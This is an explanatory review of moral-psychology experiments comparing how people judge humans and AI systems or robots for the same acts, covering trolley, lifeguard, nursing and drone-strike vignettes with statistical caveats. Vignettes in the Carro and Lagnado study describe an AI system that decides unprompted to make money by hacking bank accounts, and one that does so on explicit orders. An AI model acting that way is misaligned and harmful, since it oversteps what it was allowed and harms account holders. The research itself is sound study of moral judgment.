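# How People Judge Humans and AI Systems Differently for the Same Moral Acts

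## How moral judgments of humans and machines are compared

For *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), researchers at two Chinese universities asked 195 undergraduates to read about a trolley rolling towards five people. The main character could throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead. The character was a railway worker in some copies of the story and an artificial intelligence program in others, and the rest of the text stayed the same. The students then used a 100-point slider to rate how much blame the character deserved. The average rating was 31.6 for the worker and 44.0 for the program, and whether the character had thrown the switch or left it alone made no detectable difference.

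Moral psychologists call up such pairs to find out when people judge a human and a machine differently for the same act, and why. The gap does not always run against the machine. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about someone who had instructions to make money and decided, unprompted, to do it by hacking bank accounts. An AI system that did this got 73.8 points of blame out of 100, a human 93.9. (The pair is not perfectly clean, since the AI took its instructions from a human and the human took them from an AI.)

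When people judge the same act differently depending on whether a human or a machine did it, the difference can be called an agent-type asymmetry. The term does not imply that the difference is justified or unjustified.

### Wrongness, blame and their neighbours

The students in the trolley experiment also rated how wrong and how permissible the behaviour was, and their ratings of the worker and the program did not differ reliably on either scale. People can blame one agent more for an act they consider no more wrong, because blame and wrongness are separate judgments, although everyday talk runs them together.

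A norm judgment concerns what an agent should or may do, before or apart from anything it did. Wrongness is a judgment of an act, while blame is a judgment of how much fault the agent deserves for it. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) point out in *A Theory of Blame* that people can call an act wrong without explaining why, but need to justify blaming a person by what that person caused, intended or could have prevented. They also draw on earlier work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that judgments of wrongness depend on what the agent believed and wanted, while blame also depends on the outcome. If two people try equally hard to injure someone and only one succeeds, people judge their acts about equally wrong but blame the one who succeeded more.

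Norm judgments, such as whether an act is permissible, can also differ from judgments of whether it is wrong. According to a popular summary in Big Think, people often say that sacrificing one person to save five in the switch version of the trolley problem is both wrong and permissible.

"Responsibility" is the word that needs the most care. Researchers have used it to mean causing a harm, having a duty to prevent it, being a fit target of moral judgment, and being to blame, so Malle and colleagues leave it out of their theory. Someone who kills in self-defence, for example, is responsible for the death in the sense of having caused it, but is not to blame. A finding that people hold a robot "less responsible" than a human therefore means little unless the reader knows what question the participants answered.

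Punishment can differ from all of these judgments. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could spend points worth real money to punish people who had behaved selfishly, some of whom had first received advice from a human and some from an AI. Participants judged those who had followed a human's advice less responsible than those who had followed an AI's, but punished both equally. Although the wrongdoers were all human and only their advisers differed, the result fits a more general point in Kupfer's review *Mental states* (2026) that judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment each give different weight to the agent's mental state and the act's outcome.

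An asymmetry can therefore appear in one kind of judgment and not in another, but establishing this takes more than one experiment. Finding a reliable gap in blame but not in wrongness does not prove that the two gaps differ in size, and with 195 students spread over four versions of the story, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gap in wrongness. When the same researchers ran the trolley story again with 236 students, who this time also read about pushing a man off a footbridge, the blame gap was no longer reliable. Instead, permissibility ratings now differed in the trolley case, at 58.6 for the worker's behaviour and 50.0 for the program's. I would treat both results as tentative.

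### The path from a harm to a verdict

*A Theory of Blame* also contains the Path Model of Blame, a step-by-step account of how an observer judges blame for a harm. Researchers now apply the model to AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), for example, based the questions they asked mock jurors about harms from generative AI on it. Observers can judge a machine differently from a human at every step.

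The path to blame begins when someone notices an event that breaks a norm. If observers think that a program ought to throw the switch but a worker is only permitted to, then only the program breaks a norm by not throwing it, so the two cases differ before observers consider blame.

Next the observer asks whether an agent caused the event. A branch that falls on a parked car can make the owner furious, but there is nobody to blame. Malle and colleagues add an eligibility condition: the norm must apply to the agent, and the agent must be able to understand norms, remember them and use them to guide its behaviour. Infants do not meet this condition, but participants disagree about whether machines do, and some refuse to treat a machine as a moral agent at all. Others see the company that built the machine as the cause.

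People next judge whether the agent acted intentionally. As adults ordinarily understand it, acting intentionally requires a desire, a belief, an intention, the skill to carry it out, and awareness of doing so. People decide this in a fraction of a second when a worker pulls a lever, but when a program acts, one reader may see a decision and another a malfunction. The next steps in their moral judgment depend on which they see.

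When an act is intentional, observers consider the agent's reasons. Wanting to save more lives or believing one's own life is in danger can justify a harm, while greed and revenge make it worse. People may not apply the same reasons to a machine. Self-defence assumes a life worth defending, so an observer who doubts that a robot has one is unlikely to accept self-defence as its justification.

When an event is unintentional, observers ask whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and whether it had the capacity to do so, meaning that it could foresee the event and physically stop it. Expectations about capacity may well count against the machine, because people who imagine that a program instantly computes every outcome will conclude that it could have prevented what a startled worker could not. Judgments about obligation are harder to predict. Duties come with roles, and people in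 higher positions get more blame for what they fail to prevent, but it is unclear what position a machine holds.

The distinction between intentional and unintentional acts also separates two kinds of defence. A justification is a reason that makes an act acceptable or less wrong, such as a lawful order or the prevention of a greater harm. An excuse, such as ignorance or panic, lowers the blame but leaves the act wrong. A driver who hits the next car may say that he swerved to avoid a child (a justification) or that the car was in his blind spot (an excuse). Malle and colleagues reserve excuses for unintentional events, which is a little narrower than ordinary usage, because someone who panics may still act on purpose.

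Observers often assume the answers to some of these questions from the start. Malle and colleagues call these assumptions preset values. For instance, people take for granted that a dentist has a duty to spare patients pain. The word "robot" could plausibly work the same way, leading readers to make assumptions about intention or foresight before they finish the story.

Two of the Path Model's creators tested the order of its steps by letting people ask for information about a bad event. Participants asked about causes first, then about intention and then, for intentional acts, about reasons. The pattern held in a version where they could only accept or decline information, even when they had just two seconds to decide. The model's creators concede that it makes no numerical predictions, however, and other theories dispute that order. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive,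 and Social*, distinguish "blame-late" theories, in which people work out the agent's state of mind and then blame, from "blame-early" theories, in which they blame first and fill in the state of mind afterwards. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replies to the Path Model that the two judgments may influence each other in repeated rounds. The order matters for studies of machines because a reader who dislikes AI might blame the program at once and only then credit it with bad intentions. If a questionnaire shows blame and perceived intention rising together, researchers cannot tell from it which came first.

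### Agency and experience

Several of these steps depend on what kind of mind people think they are dealing with. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters two at a time, including an infant, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, people compared the characters on one point, such as which of the two was more able to feel pain.

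The ratings of eighteen mental capacities fell into two groups, perceived experience and perceived agency. Perceived experience is how much people think something can feel hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and similar states. Perceived agency is how much they think it can plan, decide and act, and it included self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

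Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgments. When people chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they chose which character it would pain them more to harm, their answers correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Many people picture a robot roughly as a being that thinks but doesn't feel, so they should see it as a possible wrongdoer but an unlikely victim.

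Some of the link between agency and punishment in the first of those figures is built into the measure, because "morality" was itself one of the seven capacities that made up agency. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, raise a different objection, that the two dimensions may capture how people tell different beings apart rather than how they divide up mental life itself. This is less of a worry when comparing a human with a machine, since the task is to tell different beings apart.

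### The matched vignette and its arithmetic

The trolley experiment is a vignette experiment, in which different groups of people read and judge different versions of a short written case. Its four versions differ only in whether the agent is a human or a machine and whether the agent acts. Participants are randomly assigned to a version, so the groups should not otherwise differ. Each person reads only one version, so nobody can adjust their rating of the robot to match an earlier rating of the human.

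Four versions give four average ratings, and there are two quite different things to ask of them. One is whether people blame the machine more overall. The other is whether it matters more for one agent than for the other that it acted. The statistic for this is the interaction:

(human blame for acting − human blame for not acting) − (machine blame for acting − machine blame for not acting)

The numbers in this example are invented.

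| | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 | 30 | 35 | 10 |
| Robot | 30 | 45 | 37.5 | −15 |

The human gets more blame for acting and the robot more for holding back, so the interaction is 10 − (−15) = 25 points. This difference doesn't show in the two agents' average blame, which is nearly the same at 35 and 37.5. The real trolley result was the reverse, with a clear gap between the averages and no sign of an interaction.

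Different patterns of blame can produce the same interaction of 25. For example, people might rate the human's blame at 55 for one action and 30 for the other, but rate the robot's at 40 for both. Interpreting the interaction therefore always requires looking at the four averages.

The same subtraction can be applied to another version of Carro and Lagnado's scenario, in which the instruction was explicitly to hack the banks. A human who carried out that order got 87.1 points of blame, against 93.9 for one who thought of the hacking unaided, a difference of 6.8. For the AI, the figures were 47.5 and 73.8, a difference of 26.3. The interaction is about −19.5, which suggests that an order reduced blame much more for the AI than for the human. This figure comes from subtracting the published averages, not from a statistical test. It also calls for caution because the human ratings were so close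 to the top of the scale that they had little room to rise, and because the people who judged the human hacker were recruited separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to judge the human or the AI.

### Asymmetry and double standard

A double standard is an asymmetry in moral judgment that no relevant difference between the two agents or their situations explains. An experiment can establish that people judge humans and machines differently, but showing a double standard also requires an argument about which differences are relevant and a check that participants did not have them in mind.

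Replacing a human with an AI in a story can also change what readers assume about the situation. A railway worker has a job at the tracks, a body, a few seconds to think and perhaps shaking hands. Readers have to imagine such details for an "artificial intelligence program", and one may picture a flawless calculator while another pictures buggy software from a careless company. If the students blamed the program more because they assumed it had better information, they applied one standard to two situations they saw as different. If they assumed the same information, time and control in both cases and still blamed the program more, there is a stronger case that they applied a double standard. Blame ratings alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

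Vignettes also differ from real incidents. Carro and Lagnado spelled out each party's contribution so that participants would know what had happened, but investigators of a real harm have to find that out, and the parties dispute it. Participants judge strangers in a story, with no consequences for themselves. They report blame by moving a slider, whereas people outside the laboratory show it through their words, their tone and what they do next, and others may ask them to defend it.

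Real incidents also have no matching case in which a human did the same thing. Families have sued the makers of Character.AI and ChatGPT over the suicides of two teenagers who had confided in the chatbots, but no one can rerun those cases with a human confidant. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of 199 mock jurors put some of the fault on the AI system itself. Court records do not show how much fault real jurors would have assigned it, because an AI system cannot be a defendant under current American tort law and does not appear among the parties in jury verdicts.

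## What humans are allowed to do and machines are not

People may blame a robot and a human differently because they already thought the two ought to act differently. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported what they described as the first comparison of people's moral judgments about humans and robots in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*. The comparison covered permissibility as well as wrongness and blame.

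### The runaway mine train

Their story is a version of the trolley problem set in a mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering, and unless it is diverted, it will hit a wall and kill them all. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot at a switch can send the train onto a side rail, where it would kill one other miner.

Diverting the train is the utilitarian choice, which here means the one that saves the most lives. On the opposing, deontological view, some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would save more people. Psychologists use these words to label answers, so someone who would divert the train need not believe in utilitarianism as a general theory.

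In two online experiments totaling 316 participants, people expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one miner. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the human too, yet they blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing. When the agent did nothing, they blamed the robot more than the human. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, adds that the robot got about the same blame whichever choice it made. Participants seem to have made allowances for a human who could not bring himself to act, but not for the robot.

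Participants in the 2015 study had to imagine this machine, and the groups were fairly small. Later work has weakened the claim about expectations in particular. In thirteen studies, Malle and colleagues found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas like this one, according to *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026).

### When the engineers come into view

In August 2025, Chen and Xie repeated the mine train experiment with 1,002 American adults whose sex, age and ethnicity roughly matched the national population. Some read about the repairman and some about the robot. A third group read about the same robot and were also told that the company's engineers had programmed it. A fourth group was told the same but judged the engineers, answering whether it was permissible for them to program the robot to divert the train and what they should program it to do.

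| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Diverting is what should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said that it should happen. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic case the duty to save lives can outweigh the rule against killing without cancelling it.

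Permissibility judgments were identical for the repairman and the robot. Slightly more people said that the robot should divert the train than said the repairman should. This is the same direction as the 2015 result, but the gap of 5.6 points has a p-value of 0.143. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Calculations from the published figures show that the data are compatible with a gap anywhere from about 2 points in the opposite direction to about 13 points in this direction. This is weak evidence for a difference, but it does not show that people expect the same of both.

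Mentioning engineers made a clearer difference. The share of people who thought the robot was permitted to divert the train fell by 9.2 points (p = 0.029), and the share who thought it should do so fell by 10.4 points (p = 0.008), although the robot, the train and the miners were the same. People who judged the engineers themselves were 13.4 points less likely to favour diverting the train than people who judged the robot in the story without engineers (p = 0.001).

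It is less certain that people hold engineers to a stricter norm than a human at the switch. The engineers scored 8.2 points lower than the repairman on permissibility (p = 0.050) and 7.8 points lower on what should happen (p = 0.058), both close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The programmed robot scored 9.3 points lower than the repairman on permissibility (p = 0.027), but only 4.8 points lower on what should happen (p = 0.233). There are ten comparisons in all, including the two between the repairman and the robot, so a strict correction for chance findings would lower the threshold to 0.005. Only the 13.4-point gap between the engineers and the robot would meet it.

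If the drop is real, it has at least two possible explanations. A repairman who diverts a train makes one decision in one emergency, while engineers who program a robot to do the same decide in advance that it will sacrifice someone whenever the same numbers of lives are at stake. People may accept a tragic exception but object to making it a standing rule. Or they may object to delegating such a decision to a machine at all, whatever the machine decides. Chen and Xie note that a person can hold both objections, for instance by disliking delegation because it turns a judgment into a rule.

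Participants each explained their judgment in a sentence or two, and a language model sorted the answers by theme. The objection that robots should not make life-or-death decisions appeared in 7.6% of answers about the plain robot and 12.4% of answers about the programmed one, which fits the delegation explanation. However, it appeared in only 5.6% of answers about the engineers, even though these participants were judging an act of delegation and approved of it about as rarely. The standing-rule explanation fits that figure better, but the answers cannot confirm it because the coding scheme had no theme for objections to rules. It would be useful to test a case in which a company rulebook requires the repairman to divert the train, since this would keep the standing rule but remove the machine.

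Engineers also have time to reflect, which a repairman in an emergency does not, so people may expect more of them. "Programmed" can also mean two things. Engineers may write an explicit instruction to sacrifice one person to save four, or they may train a system on data, as the makers of today's language models do, and get behaviour that nobody wrote down. Chen and Xie did not specify which they meant, and they suspect that people would judge the explicit instruction more strictly.

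### Whom the lifeguard saves

In the mine train dilemma, the utilitarian option is to act and the deontological option is to do nothing, which makes it hard to tell what people want from machines. A participant who prefers that the robot divert the train may want it to save more lives, or may simply think that a robot standing idle in an emergency is useless.

In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) used a dilemma that does not offer inaction as a choice. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat on a cold autumn day. All three fall into the water and drift apart, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue the motorboaters or the fisherman, but not both. Saving the motorboaters would save more lives, but the fisherman is the only one who did nothing wrong. Between 2017 and 2021, the team ran seven experiments, with 3,752 participants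 in total, and one web survey.

In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale. They approved of the robot about one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters. The difference for the human lifeguard was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Laakasuo, one of the researchers, later summed this up by writing that human lifeguards are allowed to make whichever decision they want, while a robot may not save the guilty pair.

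One experiment is limited evidence for this conclusion. The difference between the human and the robot was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and failing to find a preference about the human doesn't show that people would let him do either. Two further experiments, with about 450 participants in total, had similar results, although these depended partly on how the researchers described the robot's mind and body.

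The web survey, which the Finnish public broadcaster hosted from April 2020, drew about 19,000 responses. Respondents strongly favored saving the innocent party, rating the robot 6.3 out of 7 on average for saving the fisherman and 2.9 for saving the drunk motorboaters. When a motor fault had caused the crash and nobody was to blame, the averages were 4.9 for saving the fisherman and 5.1 for saving the two motorboaters, so saving two people instead of one made little difference. Respondents judged only a robot, so the survey can't show whether people judge robots and humans differently.

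In later, larger experiments, participants strongly preferred that the human lifeguard, like the machine, save the innocent party. One experiment had 912 English speakers and another had 811 Czech speakers. The drunk party was sometimes the fisherman and sometimes the motorboaters, and each participant rated both of the lifeguard's possible choices. Because the lifeguard had not yet chosen, these ratings are closer to norm judgments than the earlier ones. Among the English speakers, saving the drunk party scored about 2.3 points lower on acceptability than saving the sober one, averaged over both kinds of lifeguard. The human appeared much less free to choose than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because participants were now comparing the two choices.

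The original case also showed less of a difference between robot and human. English speakers found it almost exactly as acceptable for a robot to save two drunk motorboaters as for a human to do so, while Czech speakers rated the robot 0.4 points lower. Both groups rated the robot about 0.7 points below the human in a different case, where the lifeguard saved a drunk fisherman and left two sober people to drown. This choice is hard to defend, since it favours the guilty party and saves fewer lives.

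In the last experiment, with 915 participants, the two parties were equally drunk or equally sober, so neither was more innocent. Participants rated saving one person rather than two about half a point less acceptable from the robot than from the human, and rated saving two equally acceptable from both. In the first experiment, people had instead faulted the robot for saving the larger number.

Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out most in the situation. Across their combined experiments, people rated the robot 0.29 standard deviations lower than the human for saving a guilty party. For saving an innocent one, the gap was only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Even the larger gap is small by the usual conventions.

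The rating scale could explain part of the pattern. In the survey, 72.5% of respondents gave the robot the highest mark for saving the innocent fisherman. If a human lifeguard also gets top marks for this, differences can only appear for bad choices. But the scale is probably not the whole explanation, because when nobody was at fault, survey respondents gave the robot 5.1 for saving two people, well short of the maximum, and participants in the final experiment still rated the human and the robot alike for that choice.

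People do not always judge robots more harshly than humans for breaking a norm. In an experiment with 446 participants, a human or robot lifeguard had to choose between saving a fisherman and saving a single motorboater who had caused a crash. Participants much preferred that the lifeguard save the fisherman, but they did not reliably judge a robot that saved the motorboater differently from a human who did.

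### Medicine against the patient's will

A nurse deciding whether to force medicine on a patient has to weigh the patient's health against the patient's right to refuse. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case, set in 2035. A patient refuses medicine, and the doctor in charge has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it. As far as the nurse knows, the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse, human or robot, either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone.

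In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library rated forced medication about one point lower on a seven-point scale when a robot carried it out than when a human did. They rated the human and the robot similarly for leaving the patient alone. The same contrast appeared in three more experiments, each testing a possible explanation for it.

Participants rated forced medication lower when a robot nurse did it than when a human nurse did, and doubts about the robot's skill do not explain the gap. In an experiment with 981 participants, researchers described some nurses as precise and admired by colleagues and others as constantly making mistakes. The robot's action scored 0.6 points below the human's when both were competent and 0.7 points below when both were incompetent. Whether the patient was alive or had died of a sudden illness the next day also made little difference. In the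 last experiment, participants judged the robot nurse more severely than the human for carrying out the order, even when it came from an AI doctor.

The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?*, a public summary of the research, states that people accept forced medication from human nurses but not from robots. The experiments support a weaker claim. On average, participants preferred that both human and robot nurses refuse the order to medicate by force, but they were more forgiving of a human who obeyed it. However, they rated a human nurse with a record of mistakes somewhat higher for obeying the doctor than for disobeying, and when the patient died the next day, they rated the human about equally for either choice. They did not show the robot this leniency in either situation.

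Participants also gave these ratings after the nurse had acted, so strictly speaking they were judging an act. The ratings suggest that people grant a human nurse more latitude, but the researchers did not ask directly whether a human may force medicine on a patient when a robot may not.

Before the experiments, an anthropologist on the team read the robot version of the story to thirty residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, and discussed it with them. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought this would be worse, because a human would knowingly override the patient's wishes. Many others said that people could at least ask a human nurse for reasons, and that the nurse could check with the doctor what the order meant.

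If these residents are typical, people allow humans extra latitude because a person at the bedside can also explain, listen and reconsider. This would be a relevant difference between a human and the robot the residents imagined, but it would matter less for a machine that could do these things. The interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, before most people had talked to a machine that could discuss its reasons in ordinary language.

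People also want more from a carer than respect for the patient's choices. *Ethics 4.0* (2023), another study of human and robot carers, found that participants saw the agent who respected the patient's autonomy as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than the agent who put the patient's health first. People can evidently approve of a decision yet have less trust in the carer who makes it.

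### Where the norms part

In the mine train dilemma, the lone miner's death is a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if the side rail were empty. In other dilemmas the rescue depends on using the victim, as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body stops a trolley. Chen and Xie report that Chu and Liu (2023) studied dilemmas of this second type and found that fewer participants thought a human should sacrifice the victim than thought a robot should. Laakasuo cites a study with a similar result, in which people expected robots more than humans to save the larger number, and this gap was wider in dilemmas like the footbridge than in those with a switch.

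Many people think that using someone's body as a tool is forbidden, even to save several others, but they appear to apply this prohibition less firmly to a robot. Giving the machine more permission than the human doesn't fit the simple view that people distrust machines and want to restrict them. It may suggest, but does not show, that people want machines to save the most lives and leave moral scruples to humans.

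A result from Kneer and Viehoff (2025) counts against that conclusion. They studied the distribution of scarce resources, where the choice with the greatest total benefit can be unfair to some people in need. For instance, a hospital that gives its last doses of a drug to the patients most likely to recover may do the most good overall but leave the sickest with no chance. According to Chen and Xie, participants were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than to say the same of a human. The lifeguard experiments also count against the idea of the machine as a pure calculator. Participants cared more about innocence than about numbers, and this preference was at least as strong when the lifeguard was a robot.

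Kneer and Viehoff also suggest that the standard trolley problem often shows no difference because most people already favour saving the larger number, whether a human or a machine decides. Changing the agent can therefore shift few opinions. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 71.4% of all participants said that the train should be diverted. Differences seem more likely when people are torn about what a human should do because the human would have to use a person as a means, override a patient's wishes or choose between fairness and total benefit.

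However, people who agree on the right choice may still judge humans and robots differently. In the final lifeguard experiment, participants clearly preferred saving two people to saving one, but they judged the robot more severely than the human for saving one.

The idea that people allow machines less discretion fits the lifeguard and nursing experiments best. On this view, people are more understanding of a human who departs from the favoured choice than of a machine that does the same. The idea could also apply to the footbridge case, if people think that a human may refuse to push a man to his death but a robot may not. None of the experiments described here tested this directly. Discretion means being permitted to do either of two things, but Chen and Xie, for example, asked whether it was permissible to divert the train and not whether it was permissible to leave it alone. To find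 out whether people give humans more discretion, researchers would have to ask about both options for each agent and count how many people permit both.

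## Why equal duties still bring unequal blame

People can blame a human and a machine differently for breaching the same duty if they accept a justification or excuse for one but not the other. They make similar distinctions between humans. Two drivers who run a red light both had a duty to stop, but few people would blame a driver with a bleeding child in the back seat as much as one who was late for lunch.

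### A strike with a child in the blast zone

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz looked for this pattern in *AI in the Sky* (2019), using a military story modelled on the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile strike would kill terrorists planning a suicide bombing but would also risk a child's life. The military and legal commanders have approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

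The researchers recruited 720 people online for the first study. Each participant read about one agent and one decision, said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated the agent's blame from 0 to 100, and explained both answers. The analysis covers only about 500 of them because the researchers excluded those who denied that a machine could be a moral agent.

Only 22% of participants called the decision they read about wrong, but the answers depended on who had made it. When the pilot cancelled, 26% called the decision wrong, compared with 15% when the pilot launched. For the two machines combined, 20% called cancelling wrong and 28% called launching wrong.

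Blame followed the same pattern. The researchers first removed the main effects, which are any overall tendencies to blame one kind of agent, or one of the two decisions, more than the other. After this adjustment, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines got 7.2 points less. The interaction is the difference between these figures, 7.2 − (−7.2) = 14.4 points. In the raw ratings, people blamed the machines about equally for either decision, so the decision mainly affected how much they blamed the pilot. The effect size was d = 0.22, or 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. The researchers detected no difference between the drone and the AI.

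People may think a pilot has a stronger duty to launch than a machine does, which could explain the unequal blame. To test this, the researchers ran two more studies in which they asked people what the agent should do before revealing what it did. About 83% said the pilot should launch, compared with 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone, differences that chance could easily produce. The blame gap still appeared in the second study, where 549 people judged either the pilot or the AI, and it was 9.6 points in each direction (d = 0.26).

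These percentages are good evidence that people expected the same decision from each agent. They are weaker evidence that people considered the duty equally serious for each, because someone can think a pilot and an AI should both launch but regard the pilot's duty as far more serious.

### Orders as a justification

If the norm is the same, the difference in blame has to arise later in the judgment. Malle and colleagues think it arises when people consider the agent's reasons. A pilot who launches can point to his commanders' approval, which helps justify endangering a child. A pilot who cancels goes against a decision his commanders approved, which makes his choice harder to justify. People may see a machine as outside the chain of command, in which case the approval neither reduces its blame for launching nor increases its blame for canceling.

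The wrongness ratings fit this account. If approval justifies the strike, launching should look less wrong when the pilot does it, and it did.

The third study, with 556 people, tried to change how closely each agent was tied to the command structure. In one version, the pilot checked in with his commanders, who gave him full authority to decide. If people blamed the ordinary pilot for cancelling because it went against his commanders' approval, they should have blamed this pilot less. The ordinary pilot got over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the authorised pilot got only 8.5 points more. The authorised pilot's ratings also no longer differed detectably from those of the AI in the second study.

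The researchers kept the word "autonomous" only at the drone's first mention, hoping that people would see the drone as more a part of the military. The gap between pilot and drone shrank to d = 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance.

Both results are in the expected direction, but neither is strong. The effect of giving the pilot authority had a p-value of 0.07. The weaker result for the drone doesn't show that the new wording reduced the gap, because the researchers reported no test of whether the gap was smaller than in the first study.

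The effects of these changes can also be explained in other ways. *Hazardous machinery* found that people saw more agency in machines involved in accidents when the text called them "autonomous robots" rather than "machines", and blamed them more as a result. Removing the word may therefore have changed the kind of mind people saw in the drone without changing its place in the hierarchy. Commanders who let the pilot decide may seem unsure that the strike is right, which would make cancelling look better for reasons unrelated to obedience. Counting how often participants mentioned the commanders when explaining their ratings would have helped, but the researchers reported using those explanations only to decide whom to exclude.

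Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an order reduces blame more for a human than for a machine. In experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues, participants were more lenient towards human nurses who obeyed a doctor's order, which fits the chain-of-command account. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking scenario, however, an explicit order reduced the AI's blame much more than the human's.

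The type of order may explain the conflict. Commanders and doctors have some authority over what their subordinates do, but nobody has the authority to order a theft. An order to steal therefore gives a human little justification, though people may still see an AI that follows it as only its user's instrument. This is a guess, since no experiment described here gave humans and machines both kinds of order.

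### Sympathy for the repairman

People blamed the pilot more than the machines for holding back, but in the runaway mine train dilemma they blame the repairman less than the robot for leaving the switch alone. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found further evidence of this in three studies, where people blamed robots more for inaction than for action and humans more for action than for inaction.

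*People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (Malle and colleagues, 2025) reports thirteen studies, the largest body of work on the question. Participants applied similar norms to humans and robots but blamed humans less for failing to act. Chen and Xie call this difference "empathic mitigation", meaning that people blame a human less because they can feel for someone facing a terrible choice. One participant in their experiment raised a concern that does not apply to robots, saying that diverting the train was permissible but that "the repairman would harbor more guilt in this situation".

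In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) suggest that the asymmetry in blame may come from something special about humans rather than about robots. People understand why a person would be reluctant to kill someone, so they blame him less, but they may not understand a robot's refusal in the same way. They did not test this possibility.

Sympathy of this kind would be an excuse, as the term is used here. People would think the repairman should have diverted the train but forgive him for being unable to. If that were the whole explanation, they would consider his inaction as wrong as the robot's but blame him less. However, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, an undated draft by Scheutz and Malle, reports that in one of the 2015 experiments, 30% of participants called the robot's inaction wrong and only 15% said the same of the human's. The sample was small,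 but the figures suggest that at least some people saw the human's inaction as acceptable and not merely forgivable.

Sympathy also doesn't easily explain how people judged the pilot. He faces a terrible choice too, and it should be easy to feel for a man who cannot bring himself to endanger a child, yet people blamed him more for cancelling than they blamed the machines. Perhaps the commanders' approval outweighed any sympathy. That would reconcile the two sets of results, but the theory could then explain a gap in either direction, so it needs a test that could prove it wrong.

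At least two other explanations could account for the mine train result. People may assume that a robot foresees more than a startled human and could more easily have done its duty. They may also think a robot that does nothing is broken, while seeing a man who does nothing as torn. A good experiment would give the human unusual calm and plenty of time, and give the robot poor information and only a second to decide. People should then blame the human more if they had excused him because he could barely cope, and blame the robot less if they had blamed it because they assumed it was quick and well informed.

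### The same dilemma in Japan

Most of the mine train studies had used American participants, so Komatsu and colleagues compared Japan and the United States. They expected culture to affect norms more than blame. They reasoned that norms differ between societies, while blame also depends on working out why someone acted, which people everywhere do in much the same way.

In the first experiment, 503 Japanese adults gave usable answers about a translated version of the mine train story. When the agent left the switch alone, the robot got 30.4 points of blame and the repairman got 22.0. When the agent diverted the train, the robot got 36.3 and the repairman got 38.3. The gap for inaction was statistically significant, but the interaction between agent and action fell just short (p = 0.06). However, participants did not hold the two agents to equal norms, since 64.7% thought the robot was permitted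 to divert the train and only 54.8% thought the repairman was.

The second experiment ran in both countries at once and used a story that divides people more evenly. The agent can save the four miners by opening a chute and dropping a load of coal onto the track, but a worker will fall through with it and die. The analysis included 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans. Americans were about equally likely to find this permissible for the human (56.8%) and the robot (54.8%). Among the Japanese students, 39.7% found it permissible for the human and 50.6% for the robot.

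Participants blamed the human and the robot almost equally for opening the chute, at 41.2 and 42.4 points. They blamed the robot more for leaving it shut, at 23.7 points compared with 14.3 for the human. Komatsu and colleagues found no sign that this pattern differed between the countries, and they conclude that blame for a robot that doesn't act depends less on culture than norms do.

The figures for each country complicate this explanation. The Americans held the human and the robot to the same norm, but their gap in blame for inaction was small (d = 0.24) and not significant on its own. The Japanese gap was larger (d = 0.42), but the Japanese held the two agents to different norms. A clear gap among the Americans would have been the best evidence that blame differs even when norms are the same.

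Komatsu and colleagues reply that the American sample was smaller and that earlier American studies with the chute story had found gaps of about the same size as the Japanese one. They also looked separately at people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had left it shut. In both countries, these people gave the robot about 17 points more blame than they gave the human.

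The second reply only partly controls for norms. The researchers assume that someone who thinks opening the chute is permissible will see leaving it shut as a violation, but a person can think both are permissible. In the drone-strike studies, participants said what the agent should do, which is a better measure of duty.

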